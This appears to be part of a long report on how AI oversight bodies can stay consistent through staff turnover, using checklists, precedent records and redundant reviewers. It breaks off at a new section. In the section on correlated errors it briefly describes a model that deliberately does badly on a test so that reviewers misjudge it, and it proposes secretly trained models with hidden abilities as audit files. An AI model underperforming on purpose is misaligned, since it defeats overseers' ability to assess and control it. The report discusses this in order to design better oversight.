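In *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, Ho, Sherman and Wyman studied a 2005 change to restaurant inspections by the health department of Seattle and King County. Inspectors had been writing down violations from memory. The new form required them to mark every critical item as in or out of compliance, but they still recorded less serious violations from memory. The researchers took 15 violations whose content had stayed the same and compared citations of the critical and less serious ones before and after the change, across 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors. If the checklist reminded inspectors of things they had been overlooking, they should have cited more critical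 violations relative to the others.

They didn't, and the differences between inspectors didn't shrink either. Inspectors still had plenty to find. They cited hand-washing violations in 3% of inspections, while federal observers saw them in 76% of visits.

One item that did change was a requirement for staff safety training, which the department moved from the less serious group to the critical group, near the top of the form. Citations rose from 7.5% of inspections to 11%, though the requirement itself was the same. Ho and colleagues think the greater prominence caused the increase. They add that the evidence for training every worker is mixed, so inspectors may have given the extra attention to the wrong thing. An AI oversight body that puts one risk at the top of its template should expect its reviewers to focus more on that risk too.

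Jin and Lee's *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance* points the other way. When Florida gave its inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations, they detected 11% more. The two results may be compatible, because the main estimate from Seattle does not rule out a rise of up to about 14%.

The Seattle inspectors also had a median of 15 years in the job by 2017, and they got no training in using the checklist. Newcomers might benefit more from reminders. That would fit the evidence from retail stores, where turnover did less damage if staff followed set procedures, but the Seattle study didn't test it. Ho and colleagues recommend shorter lists that focus on the greatest risks. They tried one in more than 400 inspections and report that it worked well for agreement and speed.

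### A decision tree for the EU AI Act

In a decision tree, each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) presents one for the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems into risk classes with different legal duties. Its questions cover whether the Act applies to the system, whether the system counts as AI, whether the Act bans its purpose, whether product-safety law or a sensitive use makes it high-risk, and whether its maker must tell people that they are dealing with AI.

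The researchers recruited 78 employees of a large industrial company, who each classified an AI system. Eleven did so while researchers watched, and 67 worked alone while the software logged which help buttons they clicked.

People got stuck early on whether their software met the Act's definition of an AI system. "Safety component" was harder, because the Act defines it differently from some other EU laws, including the one on machinery. An engineer who knew the machinery definition could apply it here without noticing the mistake. Several people misclassified their system on the question about banned purposes because they considered how someone might misuse it instead of what it was for. People also had trouble with systems that had many uses or were still in development.

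The hardest question was whether any of 20 other EU laws required an outside body to assess the product. Answering it takes detailed knowledge of each law. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named this one.

Definitions and examples were the most popular kinds of help, and links to the legal text were the least useful. Only 9% of the unobserved group clicked for an expert's contact details, yet the group rated access to an expert highest. Both results would make sense if users can manage most cases alone but find a few impossible without an expert. Of the ten observed participants who answered a follow-up survey, half felt confident using the tool on their own.

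But people can be confident in their classifications and still disagree. Because participants classified their own systems, the study can't show whether two people using the tree would put the same system in the same class. Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same system descriptions, but giving the tree to only half the participants.

Even so, the places where people got stuck are informative. The tree split one hard question into about a dozen smaller ones, several of which still contained a standard. Specialists who review frontier models would know their field's vocabulary better than these employees knew EU product law, but they work with terms whose meanings are even less settled, such as "highly relied on" and "moderate capacity".

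### Anthropic's move from levels to arguments

Anthropic has tried both approaches on frontier models. Its first policy, in 2023, consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain capability level, the company needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The policy described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above mostly undefined.

In some ways the rules worked. The requirements for level 3 pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic put that level into effect in May 2025. But it was hard to decide whether a model had reached a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic explained that its preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly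 that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and those results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

Another problem was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the upper levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

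The third version of the policy, which Anthropic published that month, replaced lists of future safeguards with a standard. At each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that, for example, its model won't make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. But Anthropic now presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry. It commits itself to a more modest set of measures, and to making the strong argument only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

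Most of the public argument was about the weaker commitment. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the new version, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They also objected that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. After studying the new version more closely, they viewed it more favourably and concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

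Williams and Freund also relay a defence of the new version. Under the old rules, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has set out the company's reasoning at length. The worry is sensible, because if a rule's consequence is painful enough, people will argue about the facts to avoid it. But instead of softening the consequence, the company could have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

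The change of form matters more for consistency. Two successive officers checking the same list of required controls would mostly agree on which were in place. With a "strong argument", they have to agree on what makes an argument strong, and the policy acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment is. Anthropic hopes that third parties will eventually judge these arguments and that governments will harmonise their standards of evidence. That would reduce differences between companies, but the third parties would have staff turnover too, so their judgments could still change.

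The company kept firm rules for procedure. It must publish Risk Reports on a regular schedule, show the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, and ask any outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. Kaplow's account would predict this split, because procedural questions come up in the same form with every report, while the question of whether a new kind of model is safe does not.

### A threshold with a number in it

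The AI research threshold looks more like a rule than the "strong argument" does, because it contains a number. It has also changed repeatedly:

| Version | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: AI that can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and AI that can dramatically accelerate progress |
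| February 2026 | One threshold: AI that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Revised definition, closer to what the drafters had intended |
| July 2026 | AI that can replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI |

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 against the entry-level threshold in February 2026 and replaced that threshold the same month. A reviewer who assessed the same model in January and again in March would have applied a different threshold each time.

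The July wording covers a doubling that the company observes or expects, which helps explain why the company gave opposite answers on consecutive days in November. Reviewers applying it must estimate the current pace and what it would have been without AI, decide whether automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and judge whether progress is likely to accelerate further. If one reviewer put the pace at 1.8 times its earlier rate and another put it at 2.2 times, both would be well within METR's range of estimates, but only the second would say that the pace had doubled.

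A better measure of progress would help, but even without one, the policy could require staff to treat the threshold as crossed whenever the range of credible estimates includes 2. Anthropic says it has done something similar, applying the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. If the policy made this a rule, the next officer would have to do the same. A default for uncertain cases is far easier to write than a precise threshold, and would settle many of the cases on which reviewers now disagree.

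### When rules age, get gamed or miss the odd case

Rules about AI go out of date quickly. Anthropic's first policy specified the computing power staff should spend on drawing out a model's full abilities (1%) and the safety margin they should leave before a threshold (sixfold). The company removed both details a year later because it had found that new research can make specific methods obsolete.

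The obvious remedy is to give each rule a review date and to set triggers for an earlier review, such as models scoring so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them. The rule stands until it is reviewed. Revising rules very often makes verdicts hard to compare, because they were reached under different wordings. When a body changes a rule, its staff should therefore judge a few old cases under both versions and record which verdicts change.

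Developers can also game a rule. The EU AI Act lists sensitive uses that normally make a system high-risk, but a provider can avoid that classification by judging that its own system poses no significant risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm but doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose one system has a 1% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and another has a 50% chance of causing 2. Multiplying probability by severity gives both a risk of 1, but a method that prioritizes severity would rank the first system much higher. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns that providers who may choose the method could use "risk hacking" to get a lower classification.

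The overseer should therefore choose the test method, keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. It can also keep a standard as a backup to the rule, so that a reviewer may still stop a model that passed only because its developer had trained it for the test. Replacing the rule entirely with a standard wouldn't end the gaming, because a developer can hire people to write persuasive arguments.

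A body can allow reasoned exceptions for cases nobody foresaw. A reviewer may depart from a rule if they write down what its drafters missed and a second person agrees. American sentencing shows why someone should count these exceptions. By the mid-1990s, judges were departing from the binding guidelines in about 30% of cases, mostly for defendants who had helped prosecutors. Yang describes a study by Ryan Scott of ten judges in Boston after *Booker* made the guidelines advisory. Some went below the guideline range about as often as before, in around 16% of cases, while others did so in as many as 53%. Sentences had come to depend heavily on which judge heard the case, even though every judge consulted the same guidelines.

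An oversight body can find what to fix by counting exceptions by rule and by reviewer. If most reviewers make the same exception, the rule is probably wrong and needs rewriting. If one reviewer makes nearly all the exceptions, that reviewer either knows something the others don't or is applying a different standard, and the body should find out which.

Each rule needs an owner to do this counting, hold the reviews and answer questions about what the rule means. The owner should be a named post with a deputy, so that the body doesn't come to depend on one more person. Ideally, the owner doesn't also decide cases under the rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does both, and could be tempted to interpret a rule to suit the decision at hand.

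The owner should also write down what each rule is for, as Anthropic's drafters did for the research threshold in the July change log. Successors can then use that purpose to decide cases that the wording doesn't settle.

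## Decision records and precedent: letting past cases guide new staff

When written rules don't cover a case, a reviewer has to decide how to handle it, and that reviewer may have left by the time the same gap comes up again. A decision record is a stored account of the facts, evidence, reasons and dissents in a decision, and of the rule applied. New reviewers can learn from it how their predecessors settled such a case and why, though it can't replace the unwritten skill that is lost when an expert leaves.

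Minutes that record only the outcome of a case don't show new staff how to decide the next one. Suppose a body approves a model that solves 58% of its hacking tasks, and the minutes read "approved with conditions". A new reviewer could infer that the limit is 60%, or that any model passes if its filter against dangerous requests is good enough. Both rules fit the outcome, but they lead to opposite decisions on a model that scores 65% and has an excellent filter.

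### A record for a borderline release

This invented record applies a standard with no numerical threshold:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | No. 14. The developer wants to offer Model H to paying customers through its own website |
| Facts | The model solves 58% of the body's hacking tasks, but none of the eight that involve breaking into a company network from start to finish. A filter blocks most hacking requests |
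| Evidence seen | Transcripts of every test run, and a report by outside testers who attacked the filter for two days. The reviewers took the developer's word that its staff check suspicious accounts within a day |
| Rule applied | Cyberattack standard, version 2: the developer must make a strong argument that release won't make serious attacks significantly more likely |
| Verdict | Release, provided the filter stays on for every customer |
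| Reasons | An attacker still has to plan the attack and link its steps, so the model mainly saves experts some time. The filter stops most of the beginners it could help |
| Rejected alternatives | Release without the filter, because the model explains single steps well enough to help beginners. Delay until the next round of tests, because those tests wouldn't measure network attacks any better |
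| Dissent | One of the three reviewers thought two days was too short a test of the filter and wanted two weeks |
| Confidence | About 70% that the verdict is right |
| What would change the decision | A model that completes any network task alone, or a release that lets users remove the filter |

Facts and evidence have separate rows because reviewers often accept a fact without checking it. If it later emerges that the developer's staff took a month to look at suspicious accounts, a successor can see that the reviewers never checked how quickly staff responded. The successor can use the confidence figure to decide how much to rely on the case. A verdict that the reviewers thought 70% likely to be right deserves less deference than one they thought 95% likely.

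A year later all three reviewers have left, and a newcomer has to judge Model J. It solves 63% of the tasks but none of the network tasks, and its developer plans to sell it in the same way, with a similar filter. The earlier reviewers based their decision in case 14 on the filter and on the need for an attacker to link the steps. Both reasons still apply, so the newcomer follows case 14. Knowing only the outcome, the newcomer might have guessed that 58% was close to the limit and blocked J. If outside testers have since attacked the filter for two weeks with little success, the dissenter's objection is also much weaker.

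Model K solves only 50% of the tasks, but its developer wants to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run it on their own computer. Users could then remove the filter, and the earlier reviewers had said that this would change their decision. Case 14 therefore doesn't support releasing K, even though K's lower score makes it look safer. The newcomer might still approve K, since a weaker model could be safe enough without a filter. But they would have to make that argument from scratch and write a new record explaining why case 14 didn't apply.

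### How much an earlier decision counts

A precedent is an earlier decision that later reviewers must either follow or give reasons for departing from. Reviewers must follow a binding precedent in every case that doesn't differ in a relevant way, even if they think it was wrong. They may depart from a presumptive precedent if they write down why. A body can also keep cases that are merely informative, which reviewers may ignore without explanation, but these are examples rather than precedents in the strict sense.

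Reviewers distinguish a precedent when they show that the new case differs in a way that matters to the precedent's reasoning. For example, in *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce a promise by a husband working abroad to pay his wife a monthly allowance, because couples who live together on good terms don't normally intend their domestic arrangements to be contracts. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), the husband had already left when he signed a note promising to transfer the house to his wife. The court distinguished *Balfour* and enforced the promise because separated couples bargain at arm's length. *Balfour* still applied to couples who were together.

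No two cases are identical, so a reviewer who dislikes a precedent can always find some difference. The difference justifies departing from the precedent only if it bears on the reasons for the earlier decision, and nobody can check that unless the earlier reviewers wrote their reasons down.

Overruling means declaring that an earlier decision was wrong, or no longer holds, and that reviewers should stop following it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting, stopped excusing single swear words on live television in 2004. The Supreme Court accepted the change in 2009, ruling that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its position and give good reasons, but needn't prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied on the old one.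 But in 2012 the court threw out the commission's findings against two broadcasters because their programmes had aired before the change, so they had no fair warning of it.

If an AI oversight body finds that it approved a dangerous model by mistake, it can't leave the model alone just because the developer relied on the approval. But it can order new safeguards without fining the developer for following the old decision. It would also make sense to let a single reviewer decide that a precedent doesn't apply to a case, but require a larger group to overrule one, so that a new reviewer can't change the standard alone.

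### Testing cases against written rules

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) compared past cases with written rules in an experiment with 95 people. Some decided whether to keep or remove comments from one of three Reddit communities. Others rated how toxic social media posts were, from 1 to 5. These raters had all often seen toxic posts, and were divided into two groups by whether such posts had also targeted them.

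In one version, participants saw the written guidelines and ticked the ones they used. In the other, they saw the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new case and marked those that were good precedents. Software then derived the verdict from the decisions in the marked cases, so the precedents were binding. Chen and Zhang counted a verdict as accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done, or the group's average rating.

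Binding precedents raised accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points in four of the five groups. In the fifth, a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, the gain was 3.3 points, too little to rule out chance. Its moderators tended to tolerate doubtful comments, so Chen and Zhang think there may have been less for precedents to clarify.

The people who saw past cases also gave a verdict that didn't have to follow them. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not detectably more accurate than the verdicts of people using guidelines. Most of the gain in those groups apparently came from having to follow the chosen cases, not just from seeing them. The pattern reversed in the fifth group, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines.

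The Reddit results rest on only 10 to 30 comments per community. Accuracy here means matching past decisions, so if the moderators had been too lenient, participants would have scored well by being too lenient too. Chen and Zhang didn't measure how often two participants agreed with each other, though better accuracy should increase agreement. If two reviewers each match past practice on 60% of yes-or-no cases and err independently, they agree on 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²). If each matches it on 80%, they agree on 68%.

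Experiments with real judges give much less reason for optimism. In one, reported in *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021), 299 judges from seven countries spent up to 55 minutes on an appeal in an international criminal case. Each judge randomly received one of three precedents, which disfavoured, favoured or strongly favoured the defendant. The experiment also varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which shouldn't have mattered legally. The precedent had a barely detectable effect, probably smaller than that of the irrelevant details. Judges from common-law countries, where precedent is central to legal training, used the documents no differently from the rest.

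These results may be compatible. The judges had one precedent and complete freedom over the verdict, while Chen and Zhang's participants had 15 precedents and, in the successful version, did not make the final decision. A frontier model review looks more like the judges' task, with experienced people, a long file and perhaps one close precedent. An oversight body that only shows its reviewers old cases should therefore expect little change. It would probably do better to make them state which cases apply and what those cases imply before they give a verdict.

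Evidence from AI models, sometimes cited in favour of cases, is hard to apply to people. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared giving language models a long list of safety rules with giving them a few simple rules and example cases. On a scale where higher scores mean more help with harmful requests, Deepthought-8B scored 7.02 with no instructions, 1.20 with the long rules and 0.24 with the cases. Cases also worked better than long rules for all three models when the requests were disguised to trick them. But in one type of attack, both sets of instructions left the two Llama models more willing to help than no instructions did. The cases also came with shorter rules, so part of their advantage may be due to brevity.

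People at least want examples, which were among the most used kinds of help in the EU AI Act study by Schnitzer and colleagues. An oversight body could directly test whether old decision records help reviewers agree. It would give every reviewer the same files and written criteria, give half of them the records as well, and compare how often the reviewers within each half agreed with one another.

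### What AI bodies record

Microsoft comes closest to a working system of precedent. Its staff must report any "sensitive use" of AI, such as one that could deny someone a job or a loan, cause serious harm or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how a trained employee, called a Responsible AI Champ, then gathers the facts with the company's Office of Responsible AI and looks for guidance in past cases. If past cases offer none, or the case needs more expertise, the champ takes it to a working group of experts. Senior leaders decide cases that are both new and high-impact.

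In one case, a law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and verify prisoners as they moved around inside. The working group refused to support the first use because the technology was too unreliable in uncontrolled settings and mistakes could lead to wrongful arrests. It allowed a trial of the two prison uses, with human control and staff training. A later reviewer who knew only that Microsoft had "partly approved" facial recognition for the police would not know how to judge a request for cameras at a courthouse door. With the reasons, the reviewer could work toward an answer by considering how controlled the setting is and what would happen to someone the system misidentified.

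Microsoft also has enough cases for precedents to accumulate. It supported more than 450 sensitive-use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, or almost nine a week, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. More than 30% of them involved AI agents. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes staff drawing lessons across cases to give early guidance on new kinds of risk. A body that judges ten frontier models a year would take 45 years to make as many release decisions, so most of its precedents would have to come from the small, recurring decisions inside each review.

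Google began reviewing products against its published AI Principles in 2018. That December it said it wouldn't sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the technical and policy questions. It later let approved media companies use a narrower tool that recognises celebrities in professional footage, much as a court might find that a precedent doesn't cover a case with different facts. In February 2025 Google rewrote the principles and dropped its pledges not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools. Reviewers who inherit older decisions now need to know which decisions depended on those pledges, and they can tell only if someone recorded the rule used in each case.

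Meta's Oversight Board judges social media posts rather than the safety of AI models, but it has the most formal system of the four. Under its charter, a decision binds Meta on the post under review, and later panels should treat it as highly persuasive when the facts and policies are substantially similar. The board publishes its reasons, including minority views. Different members sit on different panels, so precedent helps keep their decisions consistent.

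Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to keep several kinds of records. Each Risk Report must review decisions made since the previous report to use riskier models inside the company, explaining how staff made them and whether they still look reasonable given what has emerged since. New staff can learn more from this review than from the original reasons alone, because it adds hindsight. The company must also disclose every redaction in the public version of the report and try to justify it briefly. When someone reports a possible breach of the policy, it must document the report and the company's findings.

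The policy's change log preserves some interpretations as well. The February 2026 wording referred to AI that doubled the rate of progress, which could have meant overall progress in capabilities or researchers' productivity. Readers pointed this out, and in April Anthropic wrote down that it meant overall progress. The log also records that the company moved from testing every three months to every six in 2024 because the shorter interval had made teams run tests often instead of improving them. A new officer considering a return to the old schedule can read why it was dropped.

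But the policy doesn't require the Responsible Scaling Officer to log judgment calls about how to interpret it. Staff might keep notes anyway. A formal log would take a paragraph per decision, and a good first entry would be the decision on whether the November finding on automated research made any existing model "highly capable".

### Mistakes that harden

The danger of following precedent is that early reviewers, who know least, will bind everyone after them. Britain's highest court treated its own past decisions as binding from 1898 until 1966, so only Parliament could correct its mistakes during that time. Research ethics boards, which approve studies on human subjects and are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the US, have faced a similar concern that precedent would make them less flexible. *Ethics Outside the Box* argues that it wouldn't, because a board can still depart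 from precedent when the departure is defensible and explain why in its decision.

The reply works only partly for presumptive precedents. Explaining a departure takes effort and invites argument, so a busy reviewer may follow a bad precedent instead. Binding precedents harden mistakes most, but they were also the ones that improved accuracy in most of Chen and Zhang's groups. A body could make precedents binding for small, recurring questions, where a mistake does limited harm and soon shows up, and presumptive for whole releases. It should also re-examine its first few release decisions on a fixed date, even if no one has complained.

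### Reasons written for lawyers

Reviewers who expect a court or a journalist to read their record have reason to leave out doubts, dissent and commercial pressure. Even without that pressure, written reasons can be a poor guide to what moved the reviewer. In an earlier version of the judges' experiment, Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, found that a weak precedent had no detectable effect on US federal judges. The rates at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45% between a sympathetic defendant and an unsympathetic one. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendants' personal characteristics. (An AI model, GPT-4o, was strongly affected by the precedent when Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment on it.)

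The reasons in a decision record may not be the ones that decided the case. If reviewers withhold their real reasons out of caution, a body can keep a frank internal record apart from the public one, and ask reviewers to write their reasons before they confer or learn what the leadership wants. Most of the problem remains, because reviewers may be sincerely mistaken about why they decided as they did. To detect such mistakes, the body would have to change a supposedly irrelevant detail in a file, such as the developer's name, and see whether verdicts change. An inaccurate reason can still make later decisions more consistent, because successors will apply it even though their predecessors didn't rely on it.

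### Secret precedents

Outsiders rarely see full records of decisions on frontier models because much of the evidence is sensitive. As a result, developers can't tell what standard they will face, and other oversight bodies can't learn from the decisions. Microsoft publishes selected case studies, including one on the review of a feature that lets its AI remember earlier conversations. These show how reviewers reason, but a company that picks its own examples may leave out the awkward ones.

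An oversight body would do better to publish a short entry for every case, with the rule applied, the verdict, the main reason and any dissent, and to list the parts it withholds. In case 14, a body could publish almost the whole record without helping an attacker. The objection is still serious for outsiders, but it matters much less when staff change within one body, provided new reviewers get clearance to read the old files.

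### Cases that go out of date

Old decisions can mislead when the technology changes. Andrew Hedrick, who reviews study protocols at Ohio State University, gives an example in *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions* (2022). An ethics board might once have accepted a survey as anonymous because it recorded only age, gender, ethnicity and number of children, but if a postcode is added, many respondents may be identifiable. Hedrick warns that things nobody worries about now could be a big deal in five years. Frontier models may raise new concerns within five months.

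The reasons for a decision usually stay useful longer than the facts behind it. The reason "an attacker still has to link the steps" gives reviewers a test they can apply to any model, even after some models can link the steps themselves. The last row of the record shows when the verdict stops applying, and the body can add an expiry date for anything that depends on a particular test or attack method. *Managing What You Can't Measure* sets a sensible standard for ethics boards: similar cases should get similar decisions unless the facts or new ethical arguments justify a difference. This answers the objection if reviewers keep the expiry dates current. If they don't, an old approval can make a dangerous model look safe, which is worse than having no precedent.

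### The unread archive

Ethics boards also tend to leave their records unused. They rely mostly on members' memories, and often learn that they have contradicted themselves only when a researcher complains. Complaints are an unreliable way for an AI oversight body to find inconsistencies, because a developer will object if a verdict is stricter than the last one but has no reason to mention that it is more lenient.

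*Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* (Seykora, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of summarizing past decisions on studies that compare existing treatments. The researchers wanted summaries that were comprehensive, valid, searchable and quick to produce, but no method met all four criteria. Holly Fernandez Lynch, one of the researchers, said in the same trade article as Hedrick that boards need to write the summaries as they review each study, because reconstructing the reasons afterwards takes too long and is less accurate.

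Some boards have set up simpler versions. *Enhancing Research Ethics Decision-Making* describes a "decision bank" at Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, a Canadian hospital, sorted by themes such as consent. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* reports that a group advising on the use of medical records in England and Wales adopted summaries of decided cases, and recommends them as a way to stop turnover among members from changing the outcome. Neither paper reports measuring the effect on consistency.

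The best remedy for an AI oversight body is to make the search for precedents part of the review. Software can find similar cases automatically, as it did for Chen and Zhang's participants, and the form for a new verdict can require reviewers to name the closest precedent and explain how the new case differs. Reviewers could still fill this in carelessly, so the rule's owner can count how often they cite an earlier case and repeat the search on a few files to look for close precedents they missed.

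## Redundancy: more than one person able to judge

A reviewer with clear rules and well-kept records can still misjudge a case, and the mistake will probably stand if nobody else can judge the case. Redundancy means that more than one person or group can make or check the same judgment. An oversight body can train a substitute, ask a second person to judge the same case, or bring in an independent outsider.

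A trained substitute takes over when the usual reviewer is ill or resigns. This reduces key-person dependence, as in the staffing calculation for the invented five-domain board, but it doesn't improve consistency while the usual reviewer is in post, because only one of the two judges any given case. A second judge decides the same case separately, so one person's mistake or unusual strictness is less likely to determine the outcome. An outside reviewer, from a different organisation, helps with a problem that two insiders may share, such as owning stock in the company whose model they are judging.

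Substituting for a reviewer and checking the reviewer's judgment suit different people. A substitute should judge cases much as the predecessor did, so the best training is to work alongside the predecessor. A deputy who has worked with the chief reviewer for two years is therefore a good substitute, but would probably overlook the same dangers and so be a rather poor check. An outsider may be an excellent check but couldn't take over immediately, because they don't know the past cases and may not have clearance to read them.

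### Two reviewers, three possible rules

The American political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in government in a 1969 article. He argued that overlapping agencies, which reformers of the time treated as waste, could make government more reliable, just as engineers build reliable machines out of unreliable parts by duplicating them. If a part fails one time in ten, and a backup fails just as often but independently, both fail one time in a hundred. The argument depends on that independence. Landau saw the same principle in the US constitution, with its two legislative chambers and its courts that can strike down laws.

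A reviewer can err by passing a dangerous model or by blocking a safe one, and adding a second reviewer may reduce one error while increasing the other. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, independently of colleagues.

If either of two reviewers can block a release, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss the danger, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But a safe model now needs two clearances, which it gets 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so false alarms rise to 19%. If the body blocks a model only when both object, the reverse happens. A dangerous model is stopped 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so misses rise to 36%, while false alarms fall to 1%. With three reviewers and a majority vote, at least two have to make the same mistake:

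misses = 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

false alarms = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The last two columns of this table show how often two separate panels applying the same rule would reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked | Panels disagree on a dangerous model | Panels disagree on a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% | 32% | 18% |
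| Either of two can block | 4% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Both of two must object | 36% | 1% | 46% | 2% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 19% | 5% |

Letting either of two reviewers block a model makes verdicts on dangerous models much more consistent but verdicts on safe models less consistent. A developer with a safe model would have more reason than before to complain that the result depended on who was on duty. A majority vote of three reviewers does better than a single reviewer in every column, but it misses more than twice as many dangerous models as a pair in which either can block.

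The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the general version in 1986. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one decision-maker can approve it. If each person approves a project with probability p, a two-person hierarchy approves it with probability p² and a two-person polyarchy with probability 2p − p². With p at 0.2 for a dangerous model, these are the 4% and 36% above. Hierarchies turn down more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones, so the better choice depends on how common bad projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

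Suppose 10 in every 100 models are dangerous. A single reviewer passes 2 of them and blocks 9 safe models. A pair in which either can block passes 0.4 dangerous models on average and blocks 17.1 safe ones. The pair therefore prevents 1.6 more dangerous releases and wrongly blocks 8.1 more safe models, or about five for each dangerous release it prevents. It is worth having if a dangerous release does more than five times as much harm as a wrongful block. The pair is better than a majority vote of three reviewers only if a dangerous release does more than about 23 times as much harm. The harm ratio is surely far higher than that for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but a majority vote may be the better rule for one that might produce more convincing spam.

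Competing companies form a polyarchy whatever rules each adopts internally, because the public faces the danger as soon as one of them releases a dangerous model. Suppose three companies train equally dangerous models, and each reviewer independently misses the danger 20% of the time. If each company relies on one reviewer, the chance that at least one model is released is 49% (1 − 0.8³). If each has two reviewers, either of whom can block release, the chance is about 12%.

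### When reviewers make the same mistake

All these figures assume that reviewers err independently, but colleagues rarely do. They read the same transcripts, learned from the same people and answer to the same employer. Sharing information, training or incentives can lead reviewers to make the same mistakes, which are called correlated errors. For example, if a model deliberately does badly on a test, everyone who trusts the score will misjudge the model in the same way.

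Suppose that in 10% of dangerous cases something fools both reviewers, while each still misses 20% overall. In the remaining 90% of cases, each must then miss one danger in nine, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that both miss is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 11%

The pair's miss rate is almost three times the 4% expected if their errors were independent, although neither reviewer has become less accurate. If the same 10% of cases fool a third reviewer who can also block, the rate falls only to 10.1%, whereas three independent reviewers would miss 0.8%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't bring the rate below 10%, but adding someone who reads different evidence might.

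Averaging scores runs into the same limit. If n reviewers' errors each have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If reviewers' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), averaging three reviewers' judgments cuts the variance to a third of a single reviewer's. If r is 0.5, three reviewers cut it only to two-thirds, and ten cut it to 55%. As the panel grows, the variance approaches r × σ², where σ² is a single reviewer's variance, so at r = 0.5 about half would remain even with a thousand reviewers.

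A noise audit measures how far reviewers differ from each other, not how far they are from the truth, so it can't detect correlated errors. Reviewers who share a blind spot will look consistent. To find it, an oversight body needs some files with a known answer, such as a model that the body's own engineers have secretly trained to hide an ability. It can then measure how often two reviewers both miss the hidden ability and compare that rate with the product of their separate miss rates.

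### Sagan's objection

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, doubted that organisations achieve the reliability implied by Landau's arithmetic. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites, he argued that backups often fail together, that people take less care when they know someone else is checking, and that organisations take more risks when they feel safer. An extra guard might also steal the material, just as an extra reviewer with access to a frontier model's weights or training methods might leak them.

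Moderate carelessness can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If two independent reviewers, each counting on the other, let their miss rates rise from 20% to 45%, the pair misses about 20% of dangers (0.45 × 0.45), the same as one careful reviewer working alone. If something also fools them both in 10% of dangerous cases, a rise to 40% is enough. The body has then paid for a second review that adds no protection, and its leaders probably feel safer than they did before.

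Sagan's objection applies most strongly to reviewers whose individual work nobody can see. When a committee issues a single verdict, a member who skimmed the file looks the same as one who read it closely. A body can reduce this problem by having every reviewer sign a separate verdict with reasons, and by occasionally giving reviewers one of the files with a known answer without telling them. One named person should still be answerable for the final decision. Otherwise each reviewer can say that another one approved the model.

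### First opinions, before anyone talks

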